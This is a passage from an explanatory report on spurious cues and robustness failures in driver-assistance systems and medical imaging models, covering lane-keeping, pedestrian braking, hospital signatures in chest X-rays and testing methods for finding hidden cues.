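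| Condition | All makes | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda | Third-party camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast markings | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1.92* | 1.31 |
| Faded markings | 0.99 | 0.55 | 2.11* | 2.60* | 1.31 |
| Partly hidden markings | 1.94 | 3.54* | 1.54 | 0.38* | 0.82 |
| Night | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.16* | 0.02* | 0.77 |
| Wet road | 2.63 | 1.10 | 8.96 | No data | 1.18 |

At night, the dashboards showed "not detected" in 12% of seconds, compared with 21% by day. The difference is not significant across all makes, but the rate was lower at night for every make. The statuses might be less responsive in the dark. However, the third-party camera's confidence was not low more often at night, and darkness alone did little harm in the German and Austrian measurements. The simplest explanation is that most of these roads had markings that cameras could detect well at night.

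Faded lines had no consistent effect. The share of "not detected" statuses rose from 14% on clear markings to 23% on faded ones for Hyundai, but fell from 31% to 21% for Toyota and Lexus. The car model predicted the status much better than the conditions did. The car model alone gave an AUC of 0.73, and adding every recorded condition raised it to only 0.80.

The share of time spent on "not detected" can also mislead, because it depends on both how often the status changes and how long it stays changed:

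share = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

Toyota and Lexus cars lost the status about as often on faded lines as on clear ones but seemed to regain it faster on faded lines, which lowered the share. For Hyundai, the typical loss lasted 14 seconds on faded lines and 5 seconds on clear ones. An inspector who compared only the shares could not tell whether a car had many brief losses or a few long ones.

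Yang and colleagues then examined the *silent seconds*, when the dashboard showed "detected" but the third-party camera had low confidence. There were 216 per hour of driving. In 78% of them, the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn, so the missing report probably mattered little. In the rest, about 48 seconds per hour, the driver was applying little force to the wheel and the car was largely keeping its lane by itself.

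In the three seconds after these unattended silent seconds, the car's side-to-side position varied about 60% more than when the status and the third-party camera both showed a visible lane, after adjusting for speed, the curve of the road and the model of car. This was an average increase of 5.4 cm in standard deviation (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 7.0). The car moved sideways by more than 50 cm in 46% of cases, compared with 6% when both showed a visible lane.

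The extra variation was about the same in every condition. It was 5.5 cm by day and 4.9 cm at night, and 5.5 cm on clear markings and 4.1 cm on faded ones. Silence was therefore no more dangerous at night in these data, although they include only 61 unattended silent seconds at night.

Some of the measured movement may be measurement error. The third-party camera that measured the car's position gives noisier readings when its confidence is low, as it is in every silent second. Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight. This is weaker evidence of real movement than it seems, because the camera's confidence was low in those seconds too. Matching a precise satellite position to a map of the lanes would show how far the cars moved.

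### Shadows and other false lines

The lane-keeping study shows that a system can have trouble without reporting it, but not which features in the image mislead it. To identify them, researchers have to change one feature at a time. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to build matching scenes with and without 14 kinds of visual disturbance, such as tyre marks, strips of road repair, the shadow of a fence, and street lamps reflected in a wet road.

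They trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without these disturbances and tested them on about 50,000 others. The seven covered the five main neural network designs for the task, which classify every pixel, find points along a line, adjust a set of template lines, search the image row by row, or estimate the formula of a curve directly.

Accuracy was the share of points on a lane line that a detector placed within 20 pixels of the correct position. The F1 score combines the share of the detector's lines that were correct with the share of real lines it found. A line counted as correct only if more than 85% of its points were, so a modest loss of accuracy could make a whole line count as missed. The table shows the average drop across the seven detectors, in percentage points:

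| Disturbance | Drop in accuracy | Drop in F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Shadows | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| Reflections | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Road damage, repairs, tyre marks and guard rails | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Over the whole test, accuracy fell by an average of 5.3 points and the F1 score by 10.5 points. But the mildest disturbances reduced accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the most severe by 19.1.

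Sunlight through a railing can cast thin bright lines on the road that look like lane markings. A detector that follows them is relying on a spurious cue, because thin bright lines mark lanes in its training images but not here. Other disturbances remove information, as when a parked van hides the real line or strong glare makes it impossible to see. A fall in the detector's score doesn't show whether it followed a false line or missed a hidden one, and a shadow can cause either error. The paired scenes are still better evidence than the Mountain View crash, because the scenes in each pair differ only in the shadow or reflection.

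Zhang and colleagues also tested four vision-language models, which take video and answer questions about it in words. The models' scores fell by 2.0 points on average, and shadows lowered them by only 0.6 points. Another language model graded the answers, so the scores cannot be compared with a lane detector's accuracy. A model might describe a scene correctly and still place a line in the wrong position.

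Small errors can disappear before they affect the steering, or they can build up until the car leaves its lane. To find out which happens, the researchers let two complete driving systems steer in the simulator. LMDrive, which uses a vision-language model, deviated by more than 28.5 cm within 2.5 seconds at a rate of 77.5% with the disturbances and 11.25% without them. Openpilot, the program behind the third-party camera in the lane-keeping study, hit a wall after failing to interpret tyre marks. The researchers chose eight scenes for each system and started the car 5 to 10 metres before the disturbance, so these rates do not indicate how often such failures happen on the road.

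The simulated images differ somewhat from real ones. On three collections of real road images, a detector trained only on simulated images had F1 scores 5 to 7 points lower than a detector trained on the collection being tested. This gap is about as large as the average drop in accuracy caused by the disturbances, so the exact size of those drops is uncertain.

The "real-world" trials used two small robot vehicles on a model road. One completed 32 of 40 runs without the disturbances and 9 of 40 with them, while the other's completed runs fell from 23 to 4. The first robot moved at 0.2 metres per second and, every half second, could choose only left, right or straight ahead. These trials confirm that the problem also occurs outside computer graphics, but a production car has better sensors and smoother control.

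People can also alter road markings deliberately to mislead a car, as researchers have shown in studies that Zhang and colleagues mention but leave out of their benchmark. An attacker can look for the most damaging alteration, whereas shadows and tyre marks aren't designed to fool the software. A system that scores well on natural disturbances may therefore still fail on deliberate ones.

### A pedestrian in reflective clothing

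Reflective clothing, like beaded paint, sends a headlamp's light back to the driver. Strips on the wrists, ankles and other joints are especially useful because people quickly recognise the movement of a human body. Kidd and Spivey (2025), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, tested whether such clothing also helps cars that brake automatically for pedestrians (*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*).

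They drove three 2023 models at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that was crossing the road in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The Subaru Forester hit it in 2% of runs, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed with low-beam headlights:

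| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips. The strips don't make detection impossible, though, because the Subaru stopped for the dummy in every run but one, and in that condition it still cut its speed by 82% on average.

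The cause is unknown. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the two systems may have detected the bright strips on dark clothing as separate pieces rather than as a whole person. This could explain the Mazda's results, since on darker roads it braked harder for the reflective jacket than for black clothes. It fits the Honda's less well, because the Honda did not respond to the jacket either. The researchers measured speed, not what the software detected, so they can't tell whether a car detected nothing in the road or detected something but did not classify it as a person.

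They also raise a possible explanation related to testing. Organisations around the world use dummies that meet set requirements, and in the standard IIHS test the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. If manufacturers developed their systems around such dummies, a good test score would be a poor guide to how well they detect pedestrians dressed differently. No direct evidence supports this explanation, because the manufacturers' training data are not public.

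Each combination of clothing, lighting and crossing direction had at most three runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests. Small differences in the table, such as the Honda's worse result for white clothing under brighter light, may be due to chance. Neither car braked for the strips under any of the three levels of lighting, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

Road workers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent fabric, not on black, so the result might not apply to them. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested that kind of clothing on four newer cars, with five runs per condition. The table shows how many times each car avoided the dummy at night:

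| Car | Ordinary clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Overall, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs with ordinary clothing and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothing. The totals are similar, but the Accord neither warned nor braked in any of its five night runs with high-visibility clothing. By day, it had avoided the dummy in the same clothes every time. Five runs are too few to prove that the clothing made the Accord perform worse, since it had also twice failed to react to ordinary clothing at night. But the result resembles the one for Honda's CR-V and shows that high-visibility clothing does not guarantee detection.

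Performance at night has improved since AAA's 2019 tests, when earlier versions of the same four models hit the dummy in every night run. After the IIHS results, Mazda said its engineers were already using them, and Honda said it would analyse this "non-standard" testing to improve future models, road.cc reported.

### Human drivers at night

People also drive worse in the dark. About 77% of the pedestrians killed on American roads in 2023 died at night, according to AAA, and Kidd and Spivey note that drivers are less able to detect pedestrians in low light. A system that sometimes fails may still be better than none. Yang and colleagues cite studies that associate lane keeping with fewer lane-departure crashes, and IIHS has found that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%.

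These benefits are a good reason to keep the systems, but they don't show that they help in every condition. The 27% is an average, and IIHS found a negligible effect on unlit roads at night, where the danger to pedestrians is greatest. The benefit of lane keeping may also vary with the light, the weather and the state of the markings. To find out, researchers would have to count crashes separately for each condition.

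A backup is also less useful if it tends to fail at the same moments as the driver. Suppose a driver overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 and the braking system misses one in 10. If the failures are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If the system misses every pedestrian that the driver overlooks, it adds no protection in those cases, even though it still detects 90% of pedestrians in a test.

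This makes the results for black clothing at least as worrying as those for reflective strips. A pedestrian in black is hard for a driver to see on an unlit road with low beams. The Honda did not slow down for one, and the Mazda cut its speed by only 30%. Reflective strips make the driver more likely to notice the pedestrian when the car does not. They offer less protection when the driver is looking at a phone, which is when automatic braking matters most.

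A lane-keeping system that follows a false line can steer a car out of a lane it would otherwise have stayed in. The driver can correct the error, but has less time to do so if the dashboard still shows that the system has found the lane. Emergency braking mostly lacks this risk, because if it fails to react to a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than without the system, unless the driver has come to rely on it.

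## Chest X-rays: cues that radiologists cannot see

A model can often pick up information in a chest X-ray that no radiologist can see, whereas a driver can see reflective strips that a braking system fails to interpret. A doctor who checks the X-ray may notice that the diagnosis is wrong, but not what led the model to it.

### Which hospital took the image

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, from Mount Sinai, or from both. The table shows how well each model ranked images with pneumonia above images without it, measured by AUC:

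| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, mixed | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals looked far better than the others only when the test mixed images from the two. On images from either hospital alone, it did about as well as the model trained at that hospital.

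Zech and colleagues then trained a network to name the hospital an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. Some of the clues were visible, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, which differed between hospitals. But the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

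Another network identified whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors on 6,254 test images. The researchers looked through the images themselves and only then found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed, a visible difference that nobody had noticed.

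### How a signature becomes a cue

A hospital's signature is harmless to a diagnostic model if pneumonia is equally common everywhere. In these data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. By Bayes' rule,

odds of pneumonia = odds at that hospital × strength of the evidence in the lungs

The odds at Mount Sinai were 0.342/0.658, or 0.52, and the odds at NIH were about 0.012. A model that recognises the hospital can therefore start from odds 43 times higher for a Mount Sinai image than for an NIH image, before using any information from the lungs.

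Within one hospital, the first factor is the same for every image, so it doesn't change their order and can't raise the AUC. In a mixed test it helps a great deal. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If ties count as half, its AUC is

½ × (share of pneumonia images from Mount Sinai + share of other images from NIH)

For the full dataset this is ½ × (0.915 + 0.799), or 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 on their test images, which is higher than the NIH model's score and almost identical to the Mount Sinai model's.

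The model trained on both hospitals scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than either single-hospital model scored there, so training on both may have done no harm in Indiana. But it made the internal test score of 0.931 misleading, because the model could raise that score by relying on which hospital an X-ray came from.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the models used the signature. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The "hospital alone" column applies the formula above:

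| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Model, both hospitals | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The models did better on the internal test when the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis. The simplest explanation is that they used the hospital as a cue. All four models trained on unbalanced sets also did worse in Indiana than the model trained on the balanced set, but this evidence is weaker because the Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals overlap.

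The 28-fold gap in pneumonia rates between the Mount Sinai and NIH images arose partly from how the images were collected and labelled. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling rules also differed. At Mount Sinai, software counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Differences in labelling, like differences in illness, can make a hospital's visual signature a cue for pneumonia.

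### Race in X-ray images

Hospital signatures come from equipment and procedures, but an image can also contain information about the patient that radiologists cannot see. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The final version appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author. Radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in such images, and the researchers describe the task as impossible for human experts.

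They used three large collections of chest X-rays, from Boston, Stanford and Emory University. The table gives the AUC for recognising Black patients:

| What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|
| X-ray from the collection it was trained on | 0.97–0.99 |
| X-ray from one of the other collections | 0.96–0.98 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, dimmed | 0.94–0.96 |
| List of the patient's diagnoses, no image | 0.57–0.61 |
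| Body mass index, no image | 0.55 |

The models worked almost as well at other hospitals, so they can't have depended mainly on one hospital's equipment. The last two rows make it unlikely that they were simply recognising body weight or common illnesses. Other models recognised race from chest CT scans and from X-rays of the neck.

The researchers then degraded the Boston images to find which features revealed race. One filter removed fine texture but kept the broad shapes, and models trained on these images did well until the blurring was obvious. The opposite filter kept the texture but removed the shapes, and models still recognised race in images so altered that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the models did better than chance.

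With any one ninth of the image blanked out, the model could still tell White patients from everyone else with an AUC of 0.90 or 0.91. Given only one ninth of the image, it reached an AUC above 0.8 in most cases, although the bottom middle ninth gave only 0.60. Banerjee and colleagues could not identify any feature responsible, so a developer who wanted to delete the information about race would not know what to remove from the images.

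### Recognising an attribute and relying on it

The researchers had trained these networks to predict race. To find out whether an ordinary diagnostic model also contains information about race, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. They concluded that diagnostic models are likely to learn cues related to race and use them in their decisions.

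The experiment supports only the first half of that conclusion. The frozen part of the network turns each image into a list of numbers, h. The original last layer computes a disease score w·h, the sum of those numbers weighted by w. The new layer computes a race score v·h using its own weights, v. An AUC of 0.86 shows that some v can recover race from h, but it gives no information about w. If h had two entries, one for cloudiness in the lungs and one for race, a model with w = (1, 0) would encode the patient's race in h without using it to compute the disease score.

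To show that a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue or its usefulness and see whether the diagnoses change. Zech and colleagues did this when they moved the pneumonia cases between hospitals. The direction of the X-ray beam can also be a cue to illness, because technicians often take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained to give answers that did not depend on this direction. It did better at outside hospitals than a model with ordinary training, which had probably been using the direction as a cue.

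The concern about race is still reasonable without such proof. If a model did misdiagnose Black patients because of their race, a radiologist looking at the same images could not recognise the cause.

### Accuracy on the line

To run a recognition test, researchers must first choose a cue they suspect, such as the hospital or the patient's race. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for harmful cues without choosing one in advance, by examining how a model's accuracy on familiar data relates to its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

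Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from a new setting. John Miller and colleagues described this pattern, called accuracy-on-the-line, in 2021. They converted each accuracy a into Φ⁻¹(a), the point on a standard bell curve with a share a of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The conversion stretches the top of the scale, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. When the converted accuracies in the two settings are plotted against each other, many models fall close to a straight line.

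If this line held for all kinds of patients, a hospital could safely choose the model with the best published score, even if its own patients were different. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had already reported real datasets on which the relation was reversed. Salaudeen and colleagues asked whether reversals also exist inside datasets where the overall relation is strongly positive.

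### How OODSelect works

The search method, OODSelect, is named after "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike the training data. For chest X-rays, the models classified each image by whether it showed any abnormal finding.

1. Train many different models on the familiar data. The researchers trained 1,800, with a wide range of network designs and settings, on four public collections combined.
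2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-back images from the same four collections.
3. Run every model on the unfamiliar data, 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. Record a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each error.
4. Choose a subset size S and search for the S images on which familiar accuracy and unfamiliar accuracy have the lowest correlation.
5. Calculate the correlation again on models that played no part in the search.

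Nobody could try every subset in step 4, so the method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. For step 5, the researchers used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings, and the last 20% for the results.

The next table gives those results alongside results for a random subset of the same size and for the images that the models got wrong most often.

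| Images in subset | Share of all images | OODSelect | Random | Most often wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Across all images, the correlation between the models' performance on familiar data and their performance on these images was 0.85. On the selected 30,000, it was almost perfectly negative, so the models that did best on familiar data did worst there. The largest subset that passed the researchers' threshold of −0.3 had 55,000 images, which they round to 75% of the total. They report its correlation as −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another.

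### What the 75% means

The figure does not mean that the best models misdiagnosed 75% of patients. It concerns the order of the models, and a correlation doesn't reveal how far apart they are. Here are two invented models, with a subset that contains 75% of the images from the second hospital:

| | Familiar data | Subset (75%) | Other images (25%) | Whole second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 78% | 98% | 83% |
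| Model B | 85% | 80% | 84% | 81% |

Model A is two percentage points worse on three quarters of the images and 14 points better on the rest, so it is better on average at the second hospital. Whether a hospital should prefer it depends on how serious the errors in each group of images are, which neither the average nor the correlation measures.

Jarvis slightly overstates the result in saying that the best models were the worst on up to 75% of patients. With a correlation of −0.46, accuracy on the familiar data accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between models on the subset, so the best model need not be the worst there. The 75% also counts images rather than patients, and the familiar data came from four collections rather than one hospital. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, gave Jarvis a range of 6% to 75%, which covers other kinds of data too. The subset was 6% for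 drawings of objects, 25% and 40% for tissue slides from two hospitals, and 50% for online comments.

The size of the subset can also be much larger than the number of images on which better models err more often. An image that every model classifies correctly adds the same amount to every model's accuracy, so it leaves the correlation almost unchanged. Suppose better models do worse on 15,000 images and all the models agree on another 40,000. The search could return all 55,000 as one subset with a negative correlation. Similarly, the correlation on the selected 60,000 images was about zero, so the other 11,433 must account for nearly all of the positive relation in the full collection.

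### Could the search have created the reversal?

The reversal persisted in models the search had never used, which suggests that luck in so large a search was not the whole explanation. Many of those models had the same design as models used in the search, so Salaudeen and colleagues repeated the test with entirely different families of networks. The correlations changed in strength, but the conclusion held.

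The subsets were not just collections of hard cases either. Subsets made up of the images that models most often got wrong showed a much weaker reversal, and the larger ones showed none. Choosing the images that looked least like the familiar ones also failed to reproduce the effect. Independent searches for different subset sizes tended to pick the same images.

To check whether a few unusual models had produced the result, the researchers also calculated a correlation that depends only on the models' rank order. It was still negative for the 55,000 X-ray images, at −0.32. They say their conclusions were unchanged, but their figures don't support this for every dataset. On the 60,000 tissue images from one hospital, the ordinary correlation was −0.62 and the rank correlation was +0.28. The evidence for such a large reversal is much stronger for the X-rays than for the tissue images.

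All these checks tested new models on the same patients. They show that the reversal comes from these images and this training data. A hospital still couldn't tell in advance whether its next patient belonged to the affected group, because the search needs the correct diagnosis for every image.

Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest area or conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. The selected images also differed from the full set in the patients' sex and race and in how often medical devices were visible. The paper uses statistical significance to judge these differences, but with thousands of images, even a trivial difference can be significant.

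A reversal doesn't prove that a cue in the image is responsible, since the collections also differ in their labels. Dack and Dai (2025) explain in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* that software extracted many of the labels from radiologists' reports and made some errors. Only one of the four familiar collections used the same labelling software as MIMIC-CXR. A model that learns the familiar labelling rules very well could lose points wherever MIMIC-CXR's rules differ, even if it relies on nothing irrelevant in the image.

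Errors in the Boston labels could have a similar effect, because a better model would more often disagree with a wrong label. Salaudeen and colleagues also tested general vision-language models without training them on these collections, and found a correlation of +0.94 on the selected X-rays. This counts somewhat against label errors as the explanation, because if most of those labels were wrong, the better models of this type should have done worse too. The researchers warn against taking the result as a sign of robustness, because such models may have seen all of the collections before, or none of them.

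The preprint says that the positive pattern "is often an artifact" of averaging. The published version says only that it "can be" one, which fits the evidence better.

### Hospital signatures in current models

Signatures like those found in 2018 remain easy to detect in public data. Dack and Dai trained networks to identify which of four widely used chest X-ray collections an image came from, using 100,000 images from each. They gave every image the same file format, compression and size, cropped it to the lungs, and put black patches over the corners where markers usually appear. The best network still identified the collection about 99% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

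Accuracy remained at 99% in a further test that showed only the lungs, heart and nearby vessels. It was 87% with only the shapes of the organs and 89% with only their outlines. Shapes and outlines contain no scanner texture, so these two results probably reflect who the patients were and how they were positioned. However, another network had drawn the shapes, and it may have drawn them slightly differently for each collection.

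*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports strong, easily learned signatures in the same four collections. Many new diagnostic tools start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train once and reuse for many tasks, so it also matters whether these models retain the signatures found in the images.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, compared 18 public models released between 2020 and 2026. For each chest X-ray, they found the ten images that each model rated most similar, then counted how many of the ten any two models shared, which averaged less than one. The models' agreement depended more on an image's source collection and view than on the medical findings. So the source of an image strongly affects how these models organise X-rays,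 although a diagnostic tool built on them could still learn not to use it.

The evidence that models actually rely on such cues is stronger for tissue slides. *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026) cites a study by de Jong and colleagues in which all ten pathology foundation models tested strongly represented the medical centre a slide came from. The models' errors also followed features shared by slides from the same centre, which suggests that the models used those features in their predictions. Later work extended the result to 20 models and 34 centres, and preprocessing the images did not remove the centres' signatures.

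The 2026 paper examines brain scans from 17 public datasets. Every model tested represented the feature of interest well within each dataset but encoded it differently across datasets, so a classifier trained on one could fail on another. A developer who finds such a failure may need to adapt the classifier to the new hospital, because removing the hospital's signature would not be enough.

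## Tests that look for hidden cues before release

Researchers found the hospital signatures in chest X-rays because they had images from several hospitals and suspected that the source mattered. A developer about to release a system often has less data and doesn't suspect any particular cue. Six methods can still reveal a hidden cue at that stage. They differ mainly in what the developer has to know or guess before starting.

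### Hold out a whole source

When developers set aside random cases for an internal test, every hospital or city contributes to both the training data and the test. They can instead hold out each hospital or city in turn, training the model on the others and testing it on the one held out. To do this, they only need to know where each case came from.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images for testing whether a model can recognise tissue containing breast cancer metastases. A network with ordinary training correctly classified 95.2% of new images from the three hospitals that supplied its training data but only 78.3% of images from a fourth, so its error rate more than quadrupled.

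A drop like this shows that the hospitals differ in some way, but it doesn't identify the difference. The comparison with new cases from hospitals in the training data is essential because overfitting can also cause a low score on a held-out source, as it may have done in the leave-one-trial-out tests of drug-response models.

The method misses any cue that all the sources share. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model that relies on the tube could pass at every hospital in turn.

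### Count results by named subgroup

A developer who suspects that a model recognises cancer by the colours of a hospital's images can use that cue to divide the test images into subgroups. The developer labels each image by hospital and diagnosis, then counts the errors separately in each of the four combinations.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used images from two of the Camelyon17 hospitals. One hospital's images have a pink tint, and the other's are more purple. They selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A network trained on 800 of these images classified 99% of the remaining 200 correctly. On a larger test set with equal numbers of images for each of the four combinations of hospital and tissue type, its accuracy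 was 55.3% overall and 9.2% for the worst combination.

The 99% accuracy reflects two errors, and the published averages imply that both fell in the same subgroup, which had only two images. Splitting the results by hospital alone or by diagnosis alone would have shown accuracies of 98% and 100%. The subgroup with no correct answers appears only when the results are split by both, and two images are too few to rule out chance.

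Counting also fails if nobody thinks to name or record the subgroup.

### Change one thing and hold the rest fixed

A developer who controls the scene can change one feature, leave everything else alone, and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The test requires a list of features to vary and a way to vary them, usually a simulator.

In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic braking system in CARLA, a driving simulator. A neural network trained on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, checked the simulated camera image for pedestrians. A simple controller braked when the network's confidence in a detection was high enough.

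| What they varied | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place together | 25 | Detection of both adults and children was unreliable |
| Adult or child | Not stated | The network consistently missed children and detected adults fairly reliably |
| Distance and crossing direction | 15 per combination | Some failures at short distance, including one with an adult |
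| Brightness of clothing | 15 each for adults and children | Adults mostly detected, with late braking for bright clothes at least once; children unreliable |
| Fog at 50% density | 5 each for adults and children | The network missed children and sometimes detected adults late |

Comparing adults with children gives the clearest result because the weather and clothing contrast stayed the same. The fog test adds little information about children because the network was already missing them without fog.

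It is less clear why the network missed the children. A child takes up fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and children may also have been rarer in the training photographs. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by placing an adult farther away, so that both appeared the same height in the image. If the network had then found the adult but not the child, size in the image could not have been the whole reason. Under either explanation, the network failed on a subgroup, which is not evidence that it relied on a spurious cue.

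Bennaceur and colleagues also automated part of the search. They wrote a grammar that lists the permitted pedestrians, surroundings and behaviours. An evolutionary algorithm combined these into scenarios, favouring those that led to collisions, late braking or needless braking. They set aside failures outside the system's operational design domain, such as those in extreme fog. The algorithm can only recombine what the grammar contains, so testing a pedestrian who falls over or a dog that runs into the road would require a new entry.

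A simulator can reveal only the cues that it reproduces. If it renders reflective strips as plain white patches, tests in it will not show the braking failures that Kidd and Spivey found on a real track.

### Vary how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Developers can't easily change a patient's age in an X-ray without changing the rest of the image. They can find out whether a model encodes age, but the experiments on race showed that a model may encode an attribute without using it. In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI Using Shortcut Testing* (2023), Brown, Tomasev and colleagues proposed a way to test whether a model uses an attribute by changing the model instead of the image.

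Their network has shared layers that feed two outputs, one for the disease and one for the attribute, such as age. The shared layers learn to minimise

disease error + λ × age error

The shared layers keep more information about age when λ is positive and discard it when λ is negative, because a larger age error then lowers the total loss. In both cases, the age output learns to estimate age as well as it can from the information those layers keep.

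The developer trains many copies of the network with different values of λ, then measures how accurately each copy estimates age and how much its diagnostic errors differ between younger and older patients. If the difference grows as the copies encode age more strongly, the model is probably using age as a shortcut. If it stays the same, the difference more likely has another cause.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to X-rays and to images of skin conditions. In some cases they found that a shortcut had not caused the unequal errors, so making the model ignore the attribute would probably not have helped.

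The test needs a label for the attribute in the training data, and it can't detect a cue that nobody suspected. Interpreting its results also takes medical judgement. Many diseases are more common in old age, so a model that becomes less accurate without information about age was not necessarily relying on a spurious cue.

### Search for weak combinations

A model may work under each condition separately and fail only when several occur together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since five conditions with four values each give 1,024 combinations. *Combinatorial testing* requires only that, for every set of, say, three conditions, each combination of their values appears in at least one test. In this example, 64 tests are enough. They will trigger any failure that depends on just three of the conditions, but may miss one that depends on four.

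Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, combined this idea with the image generator Stable Diffusion. For pictures of minivans, they listed viewpoints, sizes, colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds, which gave 18,720 combinations. They chose 1,230 that together included every possible set of values for any three of these attributes. They generated 16 images of each from a written description, then ranked the combinations by how confidently a classifier gave a particular wrong answer.

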